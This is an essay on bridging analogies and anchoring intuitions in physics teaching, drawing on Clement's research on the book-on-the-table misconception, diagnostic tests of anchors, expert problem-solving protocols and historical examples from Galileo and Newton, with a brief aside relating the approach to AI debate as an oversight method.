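# Bridging analogies and anchoring intuitions in physics teaching

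## The book on the table and the misconception it reveals

Bridging analogies are a method of teaching physics ideas that students can follow but find hard to believe. The teacher begins with a case students already judge correctly and moves through intermediate cases towards one they judge wrongly. John Clement, David Brown and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts developed the method in the 1980s, mainly for high school mechanics. Its standard example is the question of whether a table pushes up on a book resting on it.

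Physicists say that a table pushes up on a book resting on it, but most students who have not yet taken physics say it does not. Clement, in *Methods for Evaluating the Validity of Hypothesized Analogies* (1986), reported a survey of 112 high school chemistry students who had not taken physics. Of these, 75% did not believe that the table pushes up on the book, while 96% believed that a spring pushes up when someone compresses it by hand. At least 71% must therefore have believed that the spring pushes up but not that the table does.

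Clement thought the 75% reflected more than a lack of teaching. In pilot tutoring interviews and class discussions, many students heard the physicist's view and did not believe it. They held that stationary objects are rigid barriers, which cannot exert a force on their own. In *Roles for Explanatory Models and Analogies in Conceptual Change*, Clement (2013) writes that students say the table is only "in the way".

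The exact percentages come from one sample and shouldn't be given much weight, but the pattern turns up elsewhere. Brown and Clement interviewed 21 high school students individually, and 14 of them at first denied that the table exerts a force. Monash University's *Forces and motion*, a guide for Australian teachers, traces the belief to everyday experience, which leads students to associate pushes and pulls with things that move or act, such as a hand, and so to suppose that no forces act on a book at rest. Some students still believe this in the last years of secondary school.

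### Why a physicist treats the two cases as one

*Preconceptions in Mechanics* (Camp and Clement, 2010), a book of lessons from the Massachusetts work, first defines a force for students as a push or a pull of one object on another. The weight of the book on the table is the Earth's downward pull on it. A one-kilogram book weighs about 9.8 newtons (the newton is the unit of force). If nothing else acted on the book, it would fall.

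The book doesn't fall, so something must be holding it up with a force equal to its weight. The forces on an object at rest add up to zero. NSTA, the American science teachers' association, writes this equilibrium rule as ∑F = 0. The table exerts the upward force, which physicists call the normal force because it is perpendicular to the surface, and "normal" means perpendicular in geometry.

The argument is sound, but it probably won't persuade a student who thinks of the table as a barrier. That student believes a barrier can keep something from falling just by blocking it, without exerting a force. The argument lacks a mechanism by which a table could push.

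The mechanism is elastic deformation. An elastic object pushes back when squeezed or bent, and it returns to its shape afterwards. For small deformations the push follows Hooke's law, F = kx, where x is the distance the object deforms and k is its stiffness. Suppose, for illustration, that a bed spring has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a tabletop has a stiffness of a million. A one-kilogram book compresses the spring by about 2 centimetres. It pushes the tabletop down by about a hundredth of a millimetre, perhaps a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper, which is too small to see. The upward force is 9.8 newtons in both cases. How Everything Works' *How Things Work* includes a demonstration in which a ruler sticks out from the edge of a table and sags under small weights, to show that almost everything acts as a spring when slightly deformed.

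Camp and Clement extend the explanation to the molecules, which they picture as a network with spring-like bonds. This picture helps answer a question that students raise in class and that also appears in *Reconciling intuition* (2002), a University of Maryland lesson for physics students: how does the table "know" to push harder on a heavier book? As long as the table's push is smaller than the book's weight, the book keeps sinking, and the push grows as it sinks. The book comes to rest where the two are equal, which is slightly lower for a heavier book. The same table can support a feather or a football player because it deforms more under the player.

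Some students ask about an ideal table that doesn't bend at all. Physicists do use perfectly rigid bodies in their calculations, and the equilibrium rule gives an upward force for those too, but it doesn't explain where the force comes from. Camp and Clement suggest replying that even the most solid table consists of atoms with spaces between them, so a conclusion about the ideal table would be difficult to apply to a real one. They think the idea of a rigid body gets in the way of learning in this lesson.

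Clement writes that the physicist views the hand on the spring and the book on the table as "essentially identical". The claim is fairly literal, because the same law covers both, with a different value of k.

### The forces that balance and the forces that form a pair

Newton's third law concerns what Newton, in the translation printed by the teachers' magazine Connect, called "the forces of two bodies on each other". If A exerts a force on B, then B exerts an equal force on A in the opposite direction, so the two forces of a pair never act on the same object. The book's weight and the table's push both act on the book, so it is a mistake, though a tempting one, to explain the push as the third-law reaction to the weight.

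Physics educators at TU Delft guard against the confusion by having students name every force after both bodies, as in "finger on elastic band" and "elastic band on finger". Named this way, the book's weight is the pull of the Earth on the book, and its partner is the pull of the book on the Earth, an upward force of 9.8 newtons. Science-Education-Research's *An unfortunate reaction to Newton's third law* makes the same point about a person, who pulls the Earth as hard as the Earth pulls the person. The normal force is the push of the table on the book, and its partner is the push of the book on the table.

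The weight and the normal force both act on the book. They are equal only because the book is at rest and no other vertical force acts on it. Suppose someone presses down on the book with 5 newtons. The weight stays at 9.8 newtons, but the table's push on the book rises to 14.8, so the two are no longer equal. The book's push on the table also rises to 14.8, so the two forces in the third-law pair are still equal.

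Camp and Clement advise teachers to keep these matters out of the first lesson and ask only whether the table pushes at all. The second lesson can cover how hard it pushes. The students in the 1986 survey disagreed with physicists about whether the force exists, and it would make little sense to argue about its size before settling that.

### Why a good comparison can fail

A preconception, in Clement's usage, is an idea that a student holds before instruction, whether right or wrong. A misconception is a preconception that conflicts with accepted physics. The word sounds harsher than its users intend. Camp and Clement give the example of a student who believes that a moving object needs a constant force to keep it going. This belief works well enough for pushing a wheelbarrow, and Camp and Clement think physicists probably use it too when they push one. The belief that a table merely blocks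 a book from falling also works in everyday life.

An analogy treats two cases as alike in some relationship, so that a person can apply knowledge of one to the other. The target is the case that the learner misjudges and the lesson is meant to explain, here the book on the table. The mapping is the list of what corresponds to what. The hand corresponds to the book, the spring to the tabletop, and the visible squeezing of the spring to the invisible sag of the table. The spring's push on the hand corresponds to the table's push on the book, and the teacher wants the student to accept this last correspondence.

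Textbooks mostly use analogies to introduce something unfamiliar. A student who reads that electric current is like water in a pipe usually has no settled opinion about wires, and so has no reason to object. But the student has seen thousands of tables and already has an explanation of what they do, so doesn't need an analogy to provide one. When the teacher compares the table to a spring, the student notices that springs give way and, as far as they know, tables don't, and reasonably concludes that the comparison is a bad one. Clement found in early tutoring and class sessions that students readily understood the spring, but many did not at first believe that the table was analogous to it.

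A single analogy sometimes overcomes a misconception. Clement cites work by Johsua and Dupin (1987) with students who believed that a light bulb uses up electric current. Data showing the same current on both sides of the bulb changed very few minds, but a discussion that compared the current to a train on a circular track changed a significant number. Students therefore don't always reject an analogy, though rejection is presumably more likely when the two cases look as different as a bed spring and a table.

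Telling students the answer may not correct the misconception for long. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), a review of research on learning, warns that students can often repeat a correct answer on a test but return to the misconception weeks or months later. For this reason, Camp and Clement ask students to rate how much sense an answer makes to them, separately from whether they think it is true. They give the example of a boomerang, which many people are confident will return to the thrower even though this makes no sense to them. Students can likewise know about the normal force without it making sense to them. *The Springy Desk*, the University of Maryland's notes for a lecture demonstration, assumes that students already know that the desk exerts an upward force on a book, and aims to convince them that "passive forces aren't really passive".

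### Minstrell's lesson and the prior knowledge paradox

James Minstrell, a high school physics teacher, brought the book on the table into this line of research with a 1982 article in *The Physics Teacher* on how to explain the "at rest" condition of an object. He taught through long class discussions, pressing students with questions such as "How do you know?" and "Why do you believe that?" According to the National Research Council, this approach revealed many erroneous beliefs, including the belief that only active agents, such as people, can exert forces. Minstrell later compared students' first ideas to strands of yarn, some loose and some already woven together. In his experience, a teacher could add strands and help students reweave them, but rarely pulled one out and replaced it.

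The Massachusetts group started from research on how scientists solve problems. Clement had recorded scientists thinking aloud and noticed that they often made up analogies and then looked for ways to check them. In *Using Analogical Reasoning to Deal with 'Deep' Misconceptions in Physics*, Clement and Brown (1984) tried those strategies with a student in a pilot tutoring interview and found that analogies could help. Camp and Clement's later book of lessons combines the two lines of work, crediting Minstrell with the prototype of the book-on-the-table lesson and Clement with the bridging strategy. Each lesson went through at least three years of classroom trials. STEM Learning's *Using bridging analogies to teach about balanced forces* (2024), a British plan for lower secondary school, still uses the method to counter the belief that no forces act where nothing moves, and cites Minstrell's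 article in support.

Both lines of work encounter what Clement calls the prior knowledge paradox. One well-supported view of learning holds that teaching must build on what students already know, but research on misconceptions finds that a significant part of what they know conflicts with science. A teacher who builds on the belief that tables are barriers will fail. Attacking the belief directly has also drawn objections, including one Clement reports, that it may leave the student with nothing to replace it. The same problem arises in debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a less capable judge. An AI system defending a counterintuitive truth has to start from what the judge already believes, and some of that is wrong.

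Clement's answer is that correct and incorrect ideas can coexist in the same student, so a teacher can use the correct ones to work on the others. In the 1986 survey, for example, most of the students already accepted that a spring pushes back, though they denied that a table does. But the teacher still has to find out which ideas are correct, and the students can't help much because they see nothing wrong with either kind.

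## Correct intuitions that can serve as anchors

Clement and his colleagues used the word "anchor" for a correct idea that a teacher can build on. In *Anchoring Student Reasoning in Prior Knowledge*, Stephens and Clement (2008) use it both for an intuition that many students find self-evident and that roughly agrees with accepted physics, such as the belief that a squeezed spring pushes back, and for the situation that draws out the intuition, such as a hand pressing on a bed spring.

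Calling both the intuition and the case used to evoke it an "anchor" is convenient, but a student's answer about the case doesn't always show whether they have the intuition. A student who has bounced on trampolines and mattresses may well expect squashed things to push back, yet still give the wrong answer about a particular spring in a drawing. The teacher then needs a better case. A student can also give the right answer for a reason that has little to do with the intuition the teacher was hoping for, which turned out to be the more awkward problem.

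An idea is self-evident here if the student believes it without needing an explanation or relying on an authority. This excludes anything a student has only memorised, such as the fact that the table pushes on the book. A student who can imagine a spring pushing against their palm can also imagine pressing harder or using a stiffer spring, and will usually have an opinion about what they would feel.

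The line between intuition and belief held on authority is less sharp than the definition suggests. For *Reasoning Through Instructional Analogies*, Kapon and diSessa (2012) interviewed high school students about the book on the table. The students whose interviews they analysed all relied on the idea that gravity pulls things downwards, and treated it as needing no further explanation. Children get this belief largely on authority, because adults tell them about gravity by name and school then confirms it, but by the time of the interviews the students no longer needed that authority. For teaching, whether a student still needs support for a belief presumably matters more than where the belief came from.

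In a classroom, the teacher can confirm that an intuition agrees with physics, but it is less clear who would do this in a debate between AI systems.

Psychologists use the word "anchor" differently. Eric Johnson of the Wharton School and a co-author describe the anchoring bias as the influence of random and uninformative starting points on people's judgments. Someone who has just considered whether a mountain is higher than 500 metres will tend to give a lower estimate of its height than someone who has considered 5,000 metres. The number can affect people even if they don't believe it, whereas an anchor in physics teaching works only if the student believes it, and the teacher chooses it because it is true. The two kinds of anchor may work in somewhat similar ways. Johnson and the co-author suggest that a number biases people by making them think of features it shares with the thing they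 are judging and overlook the features that differ. A teacher who compares a table to a spring also hopes that students will attend to what the table and spring share.

### The 1989 diagnostic test

Whether a case is an anchor depends on the students, so the Massachusetts group gave students a diagnostic test to find anchors for physics teaching. *Not all preconceptions are misconceptions* (Clement, Brown and Zietsman, 1989) reports the test. Students answered questions about simple physical situations and rated their confidence in each answer. A case counted as an anchor for a student who answered correctly with a confidence rating above a set level. It counted as a group anchor if it was an anchor for about 70% of the students in the sample.

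For each of five cases from the test, Stephens and Clement give the percentage of students who answered correctly and the percentage who were also confident.

| Case | Correct | Correct and confident |
|---|---|---|
| A hand presses down on a spring | 93% | 80% |
| A fist hits a brick wall | 40% | 22% |
| A strongman and a log collide on railroad cars | 53% | 43% |
| Two identical carts have a loose spring squeezed between them | 96% | 83% |
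| The same carts have the spring fixed to one of them | 32% | 23% |

Only the hand on the spring and the carts with the loose spring reach 70%. The 93% for the hand on the spring is close to the 96% in Clement's 1986 survey, which is reassuring because the book-on-the-table lesson depends on that anchor.

The confidence rating matters because students can be right by luck. The question about the brick wall offered two answers, so students who guessed would have been right about half the time. Students did worse than that, and only a little over half of those who answered correctly were confident. By contrast, 86% of the students who answered correctly about the hand on the spring were confident. A teacher who looked only at correct answers would overestimate how many students had a firm intuition about the wall.

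The 70% line is a convention, and a case just above it differs little from one just below. Even the hand on the spring, at 80%, would leave about six students in a class of thirty without a confident intuition to start from. A tutor working with one student doesn't need a group threshold and can find out what that student believes. Stephens and Clement accept that a case can be an anchor for some students and not for others, but they are designing lessons for whole classes, so they need cases that work for most students.

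### Cases that the researchers expected to work

The test also showed that people who know physics and have studied students for years are not very good at guessing which cases will work as anchors. When asked about a fist hitting a wall, 60% of students didn't choose the answer that the wall exerts a force. The alternative was that the wall is "just in the way", which students also believe about the table. The case had looked like a strong candidate because everyone knows that hitting a wall hurts.

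The 1989 paper reports two more surprises, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Clement on embodied examples that don't work* (2011). One question concerned a person holding up a 30-pound dictionary on an outstretched hand. The researchers expected students to recognise the upward force more readily here than with the spring, because a person exerts it and students can draw on the feeling in their own arms. Only 65% were correct and confident, against 80% for the spring. Another question asked whether a log exerts a force on the chest of Mr T, the actor. The researchers predicted a solid anchor because students could put themselves in Mr T's place, but it was an anchor for only 53%, and 30% answered that the log exerts no force.

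Clement and colleagues offered a possible reason why the dictionary example may fail as an anchor. A spring visibly moves up when the hand lets go of it, but it is less obvious that a hand would move up when someone takes the book away. One of Kapon and diSessa's interviews suggests another reason. A student they call Jacob held a real book on his hand and did not say that his hand was exerting a force until the interviewer had piled several more books on top. Kapon and diSessa think he had to notice the effort in his muscles first. If that is common, a dictionary in a test question may fail because students can't feel its weight. This is a guess based on one student, but researchers could easily test it by giving students real dictionaries to hold.

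Jacob also hesitated over a weight resting on a spring. He said that the spring resisted a force but didn't necessarily exert one, and changed his mind after squeezing it between his fingers. So a student may see a spring in their own hand and a spring under a weight as different cases, though the physics is the same.

In the railroad question, a criminal makes a captured strongman choose between two cars, each weighing a ton and free to roll. He can ride the moving car and hit a log on the stationary one with his chest, or stand on the stationary car and let a log on the moving one hit him. The force on his chest is the same either way, because it depends on how fast the cars approach each other, not on which one is moving. The researchers expected most students to see this, but only about half did. In a tutoring trial, even a student who strongly believed it could not apply it to two colliding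 objects.

In each of these examples, the researchers relied on students being able to imagine being in the situation, and this helped less than they had hoped. A physicist sees the fist on the wall and the hand on the spring as instances of one principle, but that is almost no help in predicting students' answers, since 40% were right about one and 93% about the other. Stephens and Clement conclude that the starting case for an analogy needs testing with students, and they suggest that this may eventually help explain why studies of teaching by analogy have had such mixed results.

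### Dorothy and the carts

The case with the highest score in the table turned out to be a poor starting point. In a tutoring interview, a student called Dorothy correctly said that a loose spring squeezed between two carts pushes equally on both, but she no longer gave that answer when the spring was attached to one of the carts.

A light spring pushes equally hard at both ends, whether or not one end is attached to a cart. But many students evidently think the attachment matters, because the share of correct answers on the diagnostic test falls from 96% with the loose spring to 32% with the attached one. If the same students answered both questions, at least 64% of them were right about the loose spring and wrong about the attached one.

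An anchor of this kind is brittle, meaning that the correct intuition disappears when the case changes slightly. The intuition probably depends on symmetry. With a loose spring and identical carts, a student has no reason to favour either cart, and can conclude that the forces are equal without any view about how springs push. Attaching the spring to one cart breaks the symmetry, and a student who thinks of forces as coming from active things may decide that the cart with the spring does the pushing. On this account, Dorothy had a sound intuition about symmetry but not the intuition about forces that the lesson needed.

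The diagnostic test couldn't have revealed this with the first question alone, because it recorded answers and confidence but not reasons. Dorothy's correct answer would have looked the same as one from a student who understood the spring. Asking about a second, slightly altered case does reveal it and takes almost no extra effort.

Brittleness also has a second, somewhat different meaning. As Kapon and diSessa read the Massachusetts work, an anchor is brittle if it has a feature that the learner thinks cannot exist in the target. The carts fit this meaning too, because the student's answer depends on the two carts being identical, and the student won't find that sameness when a moving object hits a stationary one. But an anchor can be brittle in one sense and not the other. Suppose a student is confident that springs push back, whether they are long, short or lying on their side, but is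 also sure that tables are perfectly rigid. The intuition survives every small change to the spring, so it isn't brittle in the first sense, but it is brittle in the second because the student thinks a table can't do what the spring does.

Kapon and diSessa go further and treat brittleness as an individual learner's judgment, so it can't be a property of the case alone. A student they call Adam shows why this is plausible. He agreed that a compressed spring was pushing, since he could feel it, but he didn't find this self-explanatory and kept asking how the spring could "know" its natural length. His answer was right by the standard of the 1989 test, and if he had been confident enough, he would have counted towards the 80%. The spring was still a weak starting point for him. Kapon and diSessa analysed only three interviews, so they can't say how many students are like Adam, and the test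 wasn't designed to find them.

### What Stephens and Clement look for in a case

Nearly twenty years after the 1989 diagnostic test, Stephens and Clement tried to explain why some anchors had succeeded in the classroom and others had failed. They name five criteria for choosing a case, and the first two restate that test. Validity means that students' predictions are likely to agree with physics, and conviction means that most students feel sure of those predictions.

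Imageability means the case is concrete and calls up something students can see or feel. Transferability means students can carry the intuition over to the target. The related advice is to avoid brittle cases, particularly those that rely on symmetry.

Explanatory potential matters when the lesson is meant to end in an explanatory model, a picture of a mechanism that the learner believes is really at work in the target. The anchoring case should then contain a causal agent, something the student can regard as producing the force. It also helps if students can imagine performing the agent's action with their own muscles, and if the case makes visible some part of the cause that is hidden in the target. A bed spring meets all three conditions, and its shortening is the visible part of the cause.

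Stephens and Clement add advice on improving a case. It should be simple and easy to imagine in motion, so that students can picture what happens next. It may also need a marker, an object added to make a difference in some quantity easy to see.

The hand on the spring meets nearly all of these criteria. It has no marker, but that doesn't seem to have mattered. A more serious problem is that imagining pressing the spring doesn't by itself lead students to see that a table would behave the same way, so they need intermediate cases between the two. The fist on the wall fails mainly because nothing in a brick wall looks capable of pushing.

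### From two hands on one spring to two springs and a board

The railroad question was supposed to prepare students for a moving object that hits an identical stationary one. By Newton's third law, the two objects exert equal forces on each other, but students tend to think that the moving one exerts more. The strongman and the log hadn't worked, so the lesson needed a replacement, which Stephens and Clement explain as a series of repairs.

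A spring supplies the causal agent that the log lacked, but when the spring was fixed to one cart, only 23% of students were correct and confident, the worst result on this topic. Leaving the spring loose between identical carts raised this to 83% but made the case brittle. Replacing the carts with a student's two hands adds the feeling of pushing, but the case was still brittle, and students had trouble applying what they knew about it when only one hand moved.

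The version that worked has two springs in a row with a thin board between them. A hand presses on the outer end of each spring. The left hand moves inwards while the right hand stays still, and the question is which hand feels the greater force.

Suppose the springs are identical, each with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, and the left hand moves 10 centimetres and stops. The board moves 5 centimetres and comes to rest, leaving each spring 5 centimetres shorter. By Hooke's law, each spring pushes with 200 × 0.05 = 10 newtons on the board at one end and on a hand at the other. The hand that moved and the hand that stayed still therefore feel the same force. If one spring had pushed harder, the board would have kept moving towards the other spring until the two pushes were equal.

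A student who expects the moving hand to feel more force should expect the spring on that side to be more squashed. A single spring gives the student nothing to compare, but with the board in the middle, the student can see that the two springs have shortened by the same amount. Keeping one hand still removes the symmetry, so the student can't reach the right answer just by noticing that both sides are doing the same thing.

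The repaired case, with two springs and a board, is more complicated than one spring, and Stephens and Clement doubt that students can easily imagine how it behaves. However, a teacher can demonstrate it with real springs, which they think makes up for the difficulty. The lesson also kept the brittle case of two hands on one spring alongside the new one, so a brittle anchor may still be of some use as long as the lesson doesn't depend on it alone.

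The evidence for the repaired case is weaker than for the cases in the table. It wasn't on the diagnostic test, and Stephens and Clement rely on classroom videotapes to show that students answered correctly and with conviction. Students in the unit that included it gained more than a control group, but the unit also contained other cases and a lot of discussion, so the gain can't be attributed to the anchor alone.

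Stephens and Clement describe a similar repair to the fist-on-the-wall example. They put a spring between the person and the wall, with a board on the end for the person to push. Students then compare the force of the hand on the board with the force of the spring on the board, and the teacher asks what would happen to the board if one were larger. At first students attribute the push to the spring, not the wall. The unit later introduces spring-like molecular bonds, which are meant to explain how the wall itself can push.

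### Whether the criteria could predict a new anchor

Stephens and Clement hope the criteria will help people design anchors for other subjects. But they arrived at the list by studying cases whose results they already knew. They began with strategies that experts and the curriculum's authors had used, checked them against successful and unsuccessful cases, and then looked for further features that the successes shared. A list made this way will fit those cases fairly well even if some of the features are accidental.

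The criteria of validity, conviction and transferability can't be used to predict whether a new case will work as an anchor, because they describe how students respond and can only be checked by asking students. From a description of the case, a designer could judge only its imageability, its explanatory potential and whether it follows the advice about markers and simplicity.

In the two comparisons that Stephens and Clement make, explanatory potential separates the successes from the failures better than imageability does. They judge that the two failures, the fist and the strongman, are imageable too. But both failures lack a causal agent, while both repaired cases have a spring. However, the carts with the spring fixed to one of them have the same sort of causal agent, and they did about as badly as the fist. A causal agent may be necessary for a good anchor of this type, but it isn't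 enough.

Testing how much the criteria can predict would require rating new cases before any student had seen them, then giving students a test like the one from 1989. Stephens and Clement report no such trial. They expect the criteria to help weed out cases that are unlikely to work, and they stress that anchors still have to be developed by testing them on students.

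## How bridging cases carry an intuition to the target

Even with a well-tested anchor, a student can be certain that a spring pushes back and still think that a table is nothing like a spring. Clement developed his approach to this problem by watching how experts settled doubts about their own analogies.

### Ten experts and a wide spring

Clement recorded ten professors and advanced graduate students in technical fields while they thought aloud about a problem. A weight hangs from a spring, which is then replaced with one made of the same wire, with the same number of coils, but with coils twice as wide. Does the new spring stretch more, less or the same amount? The interviewer did little more than remind people to keep talking and, once they had an answer, ask how confident they were and whether they could become more confident. These questions often prompted them to resume work. Some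 solutions took up to 90 minutes.

All ten solvers favoured the correct answer, that the wide spring stretches more. Eight of them came up with 38 analogies of their own. Clement counted 31 of these, from seven people, as significant, meaning that the solver used the analogy to find or check a solution. *Model Construction and Criticism Cycles in Expert Reasoning* (Clement, 1993) lists some of them, including blocks of foam rubber with large and small air holes, electrical circuits, and molecules in crystals. Several solvers thought of a horizontal rod with a weight on its end. A long rod bends more than a short one under the same weight, so a wide coil, which has more wire in it, should stretch more than a narrow one.

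These counts are weak evidence of how often scientists reason like this. Spontaneous analogies are hard to record, so Clement (1981), in *Analogy Generation in Scientific Problem Solving*, chose people known for creative work. The recordings are more useful for studying what people do with an analogy once they have it.

A solver who thinks of the rod needs to know how rods behave and whether a spring behaves like a rod. Most solvers were sure that long rods bend more, but they found it much harder to decide whether a spring behaves like a rod. One spent a large part of a 45-minute solution on that question. Students have the same difficulty connecting two cases when they accept that a spring pushes back but deny that a table does.

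A further analogy doesn't always help with this. Clement (1982), in *Analogical Reasoning Patterns In Expert Problem Solving*, describes a solver who wanted to know whether the stretch grows in proportion to the width of the coil, or to its square or cube. He compared the bending rod to two pipes fastened together, with the upper one stretching and the lower one shortening. This could have taught him more about rods, but not whether springs are like them. (The cube is right, so the wide spring stretches eight times as far.)

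### The wheel without a rim

Clement describes three ways experts checked whether two cases were really alike. They compared the cases' key features, built an intermediate case, or looked for a change that would turn one case into the other without affecting the relationship they cared about. His examples come from a larger group of 20 experts working on various problems.

In one problem, solvers had to decide whether a heavy wheel is easier to roll up a hill by pushing at the top of the wheel or at the level of the axle, with both pushes parallel to the slope. One solver thought of a heavy lever standing on the hill, hinged at its foot. Pushing near the top of the lever takes less force than pushing halfway up, so the same should be true of the wheel. He then compared the two cases and noticed that the lever turns about a fixed fulcrum, while the point where the wheel touches the ground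 keeps moving.

The comparison gave him a reason to doubt the analogy but couldn't show whether the mismatch mattered. So he imagined the wheel without its rim, as a set of spokes. At any moment one spoke stands on the ground and works as a lever with its fulcrum at the foot. As the wheel rolls, the next spoke takes over. With enough spokes, the motion is very close to that of an ordinary wheel, and the moving fulcrum turns out to be a series of fixed ones.

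The set of spokes is a bridge, an intermediate case that shares important features with both the anchor and the target. Clement (2018), in *Reasoning Patterns in Galileo's Analysis of Machines and in Expert Protocols*, defines a bridge slightly more strictly, as a case that is closer to both the anchor and the target than they are to each other.

The lever was a good analogy, and it also gives the size of the advantage. Suppose the wheel's weight pulls it back down the slope with 400 newtons. That pull acts at the centre of the wheel, one radius from the ground. A push at axle height acts at the same distance, so it has to be 400 newtons to hold the wheel. A push at the top acts two radii from the ground, so 200 newtons is enough.

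Clement finds a similar arrangement in Galileo's treatise on machines. Galileo explains the windlass, a large upright wheel for hoisting loads, as "nothing but a perpetual lever". He then says that a ship's capstan differs from a windlass only in being horizontal. Clement reads the windlass as a bridge between the lever and the capstan, because it works in a vertical plane like the lever and has ropes and concentric circles like the capstan. This is Clement's interpretation of the order in which Galileo discusses the machines, and Galileo may have had other reasons for that order.

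### Square and hexagonal doughnuts

In the doughnut problem, solvers have to find the volume of a doughnut without calculus. One solver guessed that it would equal the volume of the cylinder made by cutting the doughnut and straightening it out. The length of the cylinder wasn't obvious, because a doughnut is longer around the outside than around the hole. He chose the length of the circle running through the middle of the dough, but was only 70% sure.

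He then imagined a square doughnut made from four straight pieces, with ends cut at an angle to meet at the corners. Joined end to end, the four pieces make one long cylinder with slanted ends. A slanted end doesn't change the volume if the length is measured along the middle, because the slant adds as much on one side as it removes on the other. So the rule is exact for the square doughnut. This raised his confidence to 85%. He reached the same conclusion for a hexagonal doughnut, and his confidence rose to 100%.

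The hexagon helped because the rule is exact for doughnuts with straight sides, and the more sides they have, the closer they come to the round doughnut. If the circle through the middle of the dough has a radius of 4 centimetres, it is about 25.1 centimetres long. A square with its corners on that circle has a perimeter of 22.6 centimetres, a hexagon 24.0 and a twelve-sided figure 24.8. Taking the limit could turn this into a proof. Clement reports nothing beyond the hexagon, so the solver was 100% confident of a correct answer that he hadn't quite proved.

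### Changes that leave the relationship intact

Adding sides to the doughnut one at a time comes close to the third way of checking an analogy, which is to find a conserving transformation. Clement (2004), in *Imagistic Processes in Analogical Reasoning*, defines a transformation as an action that changes one system into another. The transformation conserves a relationship if the relationship is the same in both systems. For example, you can find the area of a parallelogram by cutting a triangle off one end and moving it to the other, which makes a rectangle with the same area.

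Another solver transformed the wheel problem by tilting the hill until it was almost a vertical cliff and giving the wheel and the cliff gear teeth so that the wheel couldn't slip. He never questioned either change, presumably because neither seemed to affect where it is best to push. The new version reminded him of a pulley, in which a person pulls on one end of the rope and the fixed end carries half the load. He thought that if the wheel weighed 10 pounds, a pull of 5 pounds at its edge would be enough, with the cliff supporting the other 5.

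Clement thinks that checking an analogy by finding a transformation between the two cases may take less work than comparing their features. The person has to judge only whether one change is unimportant, instead of whether the similarities, which can be numerous, are important enough. That judgment is still an intuition, though, and Clement says psychologists don't understand well where such intuitions come from.

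The solver who spent so long on the bending rod tried all of these methods. He noticed that a bending rod gets steeper towards its free end, whereas the wire of a stretched spring has the same slope all the way down. He imagined a flat spring made of zigzagging wire as a bridge, but he couldn't reconcile the bending in the zigzag with the constant slope of the real spring, so he dropped the idea. He also imagined bending the rod, then rolling it up into a coil. The loops of this coil would lie further apart towards the bottom, but those of a real spring don't. If rolling up the rod leaves the bending intact, a spring can't stretch mainly by bending.

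A spring with hexagonal coils, and then one with square coils, finally worked. He was confident that a hexagonal coil would behave much like a round one. Looking at the straight sides, he saw that pulling down on one side bends it and also makes it act as a wrench that twists the next side. Twisting is the main way that springs stretch, which he hadn't known before. A longer side twists the next one more easily, so a wider spring should still stretch further. He now put his confidence at 99%.

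The bending rod had led one solver to a correct prediction for a largely wrong reason, and the square coil gave him a better reason. Bridges can therefore do more than confirm an analogy. But the study can't show that they help people tell true conclusions from false ones, because all ten solvers favoured the right answer about the spring. The examples Clement picks out also end in correct answers, so they show confidence rising in people who were already right.

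### Falling bodies and a cannonball

Clement also finds bridges in the history of physics. In 1585 the Italian mathematician Giovanni Battista Benedetti argued against Aristotle's claim that a heavy body falls much faster than a light one. He imagined two equal bodies falling side by side, and next to them a single body as heavy as both together. If a thin thread joins the two equal bodies, they become one body of double the weight. On Aristotle's view they should then suddenly fall much faster, but it is hard to believe that a thread could have this effect.

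Benedetti's thread argument relies on the reader finding something implausible, whereas Galileo's version derives a contradiction from assumptions that his opponent has accepted. In the translation on the University of Virginia's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*, a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small one with a speed of four. Tied together, they should fall at less than eight, because the small stone holds back the large one. But together they are heavier than the large stone alone, so they should also fall at more than eight.

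A bridging case can extend a conclusion only across the differences it covers. The thread leaves the material of the bodies unchanged, so the argument doesn't show whether lead falls faster than wood. Galileo considered it conclusive only for bodies of the same density relative to water. In the 1590s he still believed that denser bodies would fall faster in a vacuum, and he saw no conflict between the two ideas.

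Newton's bridge connects a falling object with the moon. The moon is not obviously falling, since it never gets closer to the ground. Newton imagined a cannon on a high mountain. A ball dropped from the mountain falls straight down, and a ball fired horizontally lands some distance away. The faster the ball is fired, the further it travels before landing, and if it is fired fast enough, it never lands and circles the Earth.

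Near the ground, an object falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, whatever its horizontal speed. The Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over about 7.9 kilometres. So without air, a ball travelling at 7.9 kilometres per second would fall as fast as the ground curves away beneath it.

Increasing the launch speed is a conserving transformation, because gravity causes the fall at every speed. Getting from the cannonball to the real moon also requires increasing the distance. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the mountain is, and gravity there is about 3,600 times weaker, so the moon falls only 1.4 millimetres towards the Earth each second. This step conserves the cause of the fall but not its size, so anyone who uses a chain like this needs to be clear about which of the two it is supposed to conserve.

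### What the inference amounts to

Clement's account of how bridging works comes down to four steps:

1. The learner imagines or meets a bridge that shares important features with both the anchor and the target.
2. The learner asks whether the bridge is like the target in the relationship that matters.
3. The learner asks whether the anchor is like the bridge in that same relationship.
4. If the answer to both questions is a confident yes, this is evidence that the anchor is like the target.

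Clement calls the last step, from "A is like B" and "B is like C" to "A is like C", analogical transitivity. He warns that this is plausible reasoning and lacks the force of a logical implication. In the 1981 paper, he explains that when a solver confirms a link in the chain, the link has generally become "intuitively compelling" but has not been proved.

The inference depends on both links concerning the same relationship. If "like" meant having exactly the same value of some quantity, such as upward force, the conclusion would always follow. But people don't usually judge likeness this way. They may accept one link because two things look alike and the next because two things feel alike. The conclusion then doesn't follow, so a chain that starts from a true intuition can lead to a false belief.

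Adding a bridge also gives the student another comparison to doubt. Suppose a student is 70% sure that a table is like a spring. The teacher inserts a flexible board, and the student is 95% sure that the board is like the spring and 95% sure that the table is like the board. If the doubts are independent, the student should be about 90% sure that both links hold, up from 70%. But if the student were only 80% sure of each link, the result would be 64%, which is worse than the direct comparison. With these assumptions, a bridge helps only if the student is more than about 84% sure of each link. Real doubts probably aren't independent, but the calculation suggests that a mediocre bridge could be less convincing than no bridge.

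Clement asks why experts use bridges, since they replace one comparison with two and each still needs checking. He answers that experts often compare two cases by imagining both in motion and noticing whether they behave, or feel, the same. This is easier when the cases look alike. The solver who thought of the pulley doubted the analogy because pulling a rope didn't feel like pushing a wheel. He then imagined tying a rope to one of the gear teeth at the edge of the wheel. This resembled both pushing the wheel at that point and pulling on a pulley, and he said the pulley analogy was starting to feel right. As he spoke, he held out his hands as if pulling a rope.

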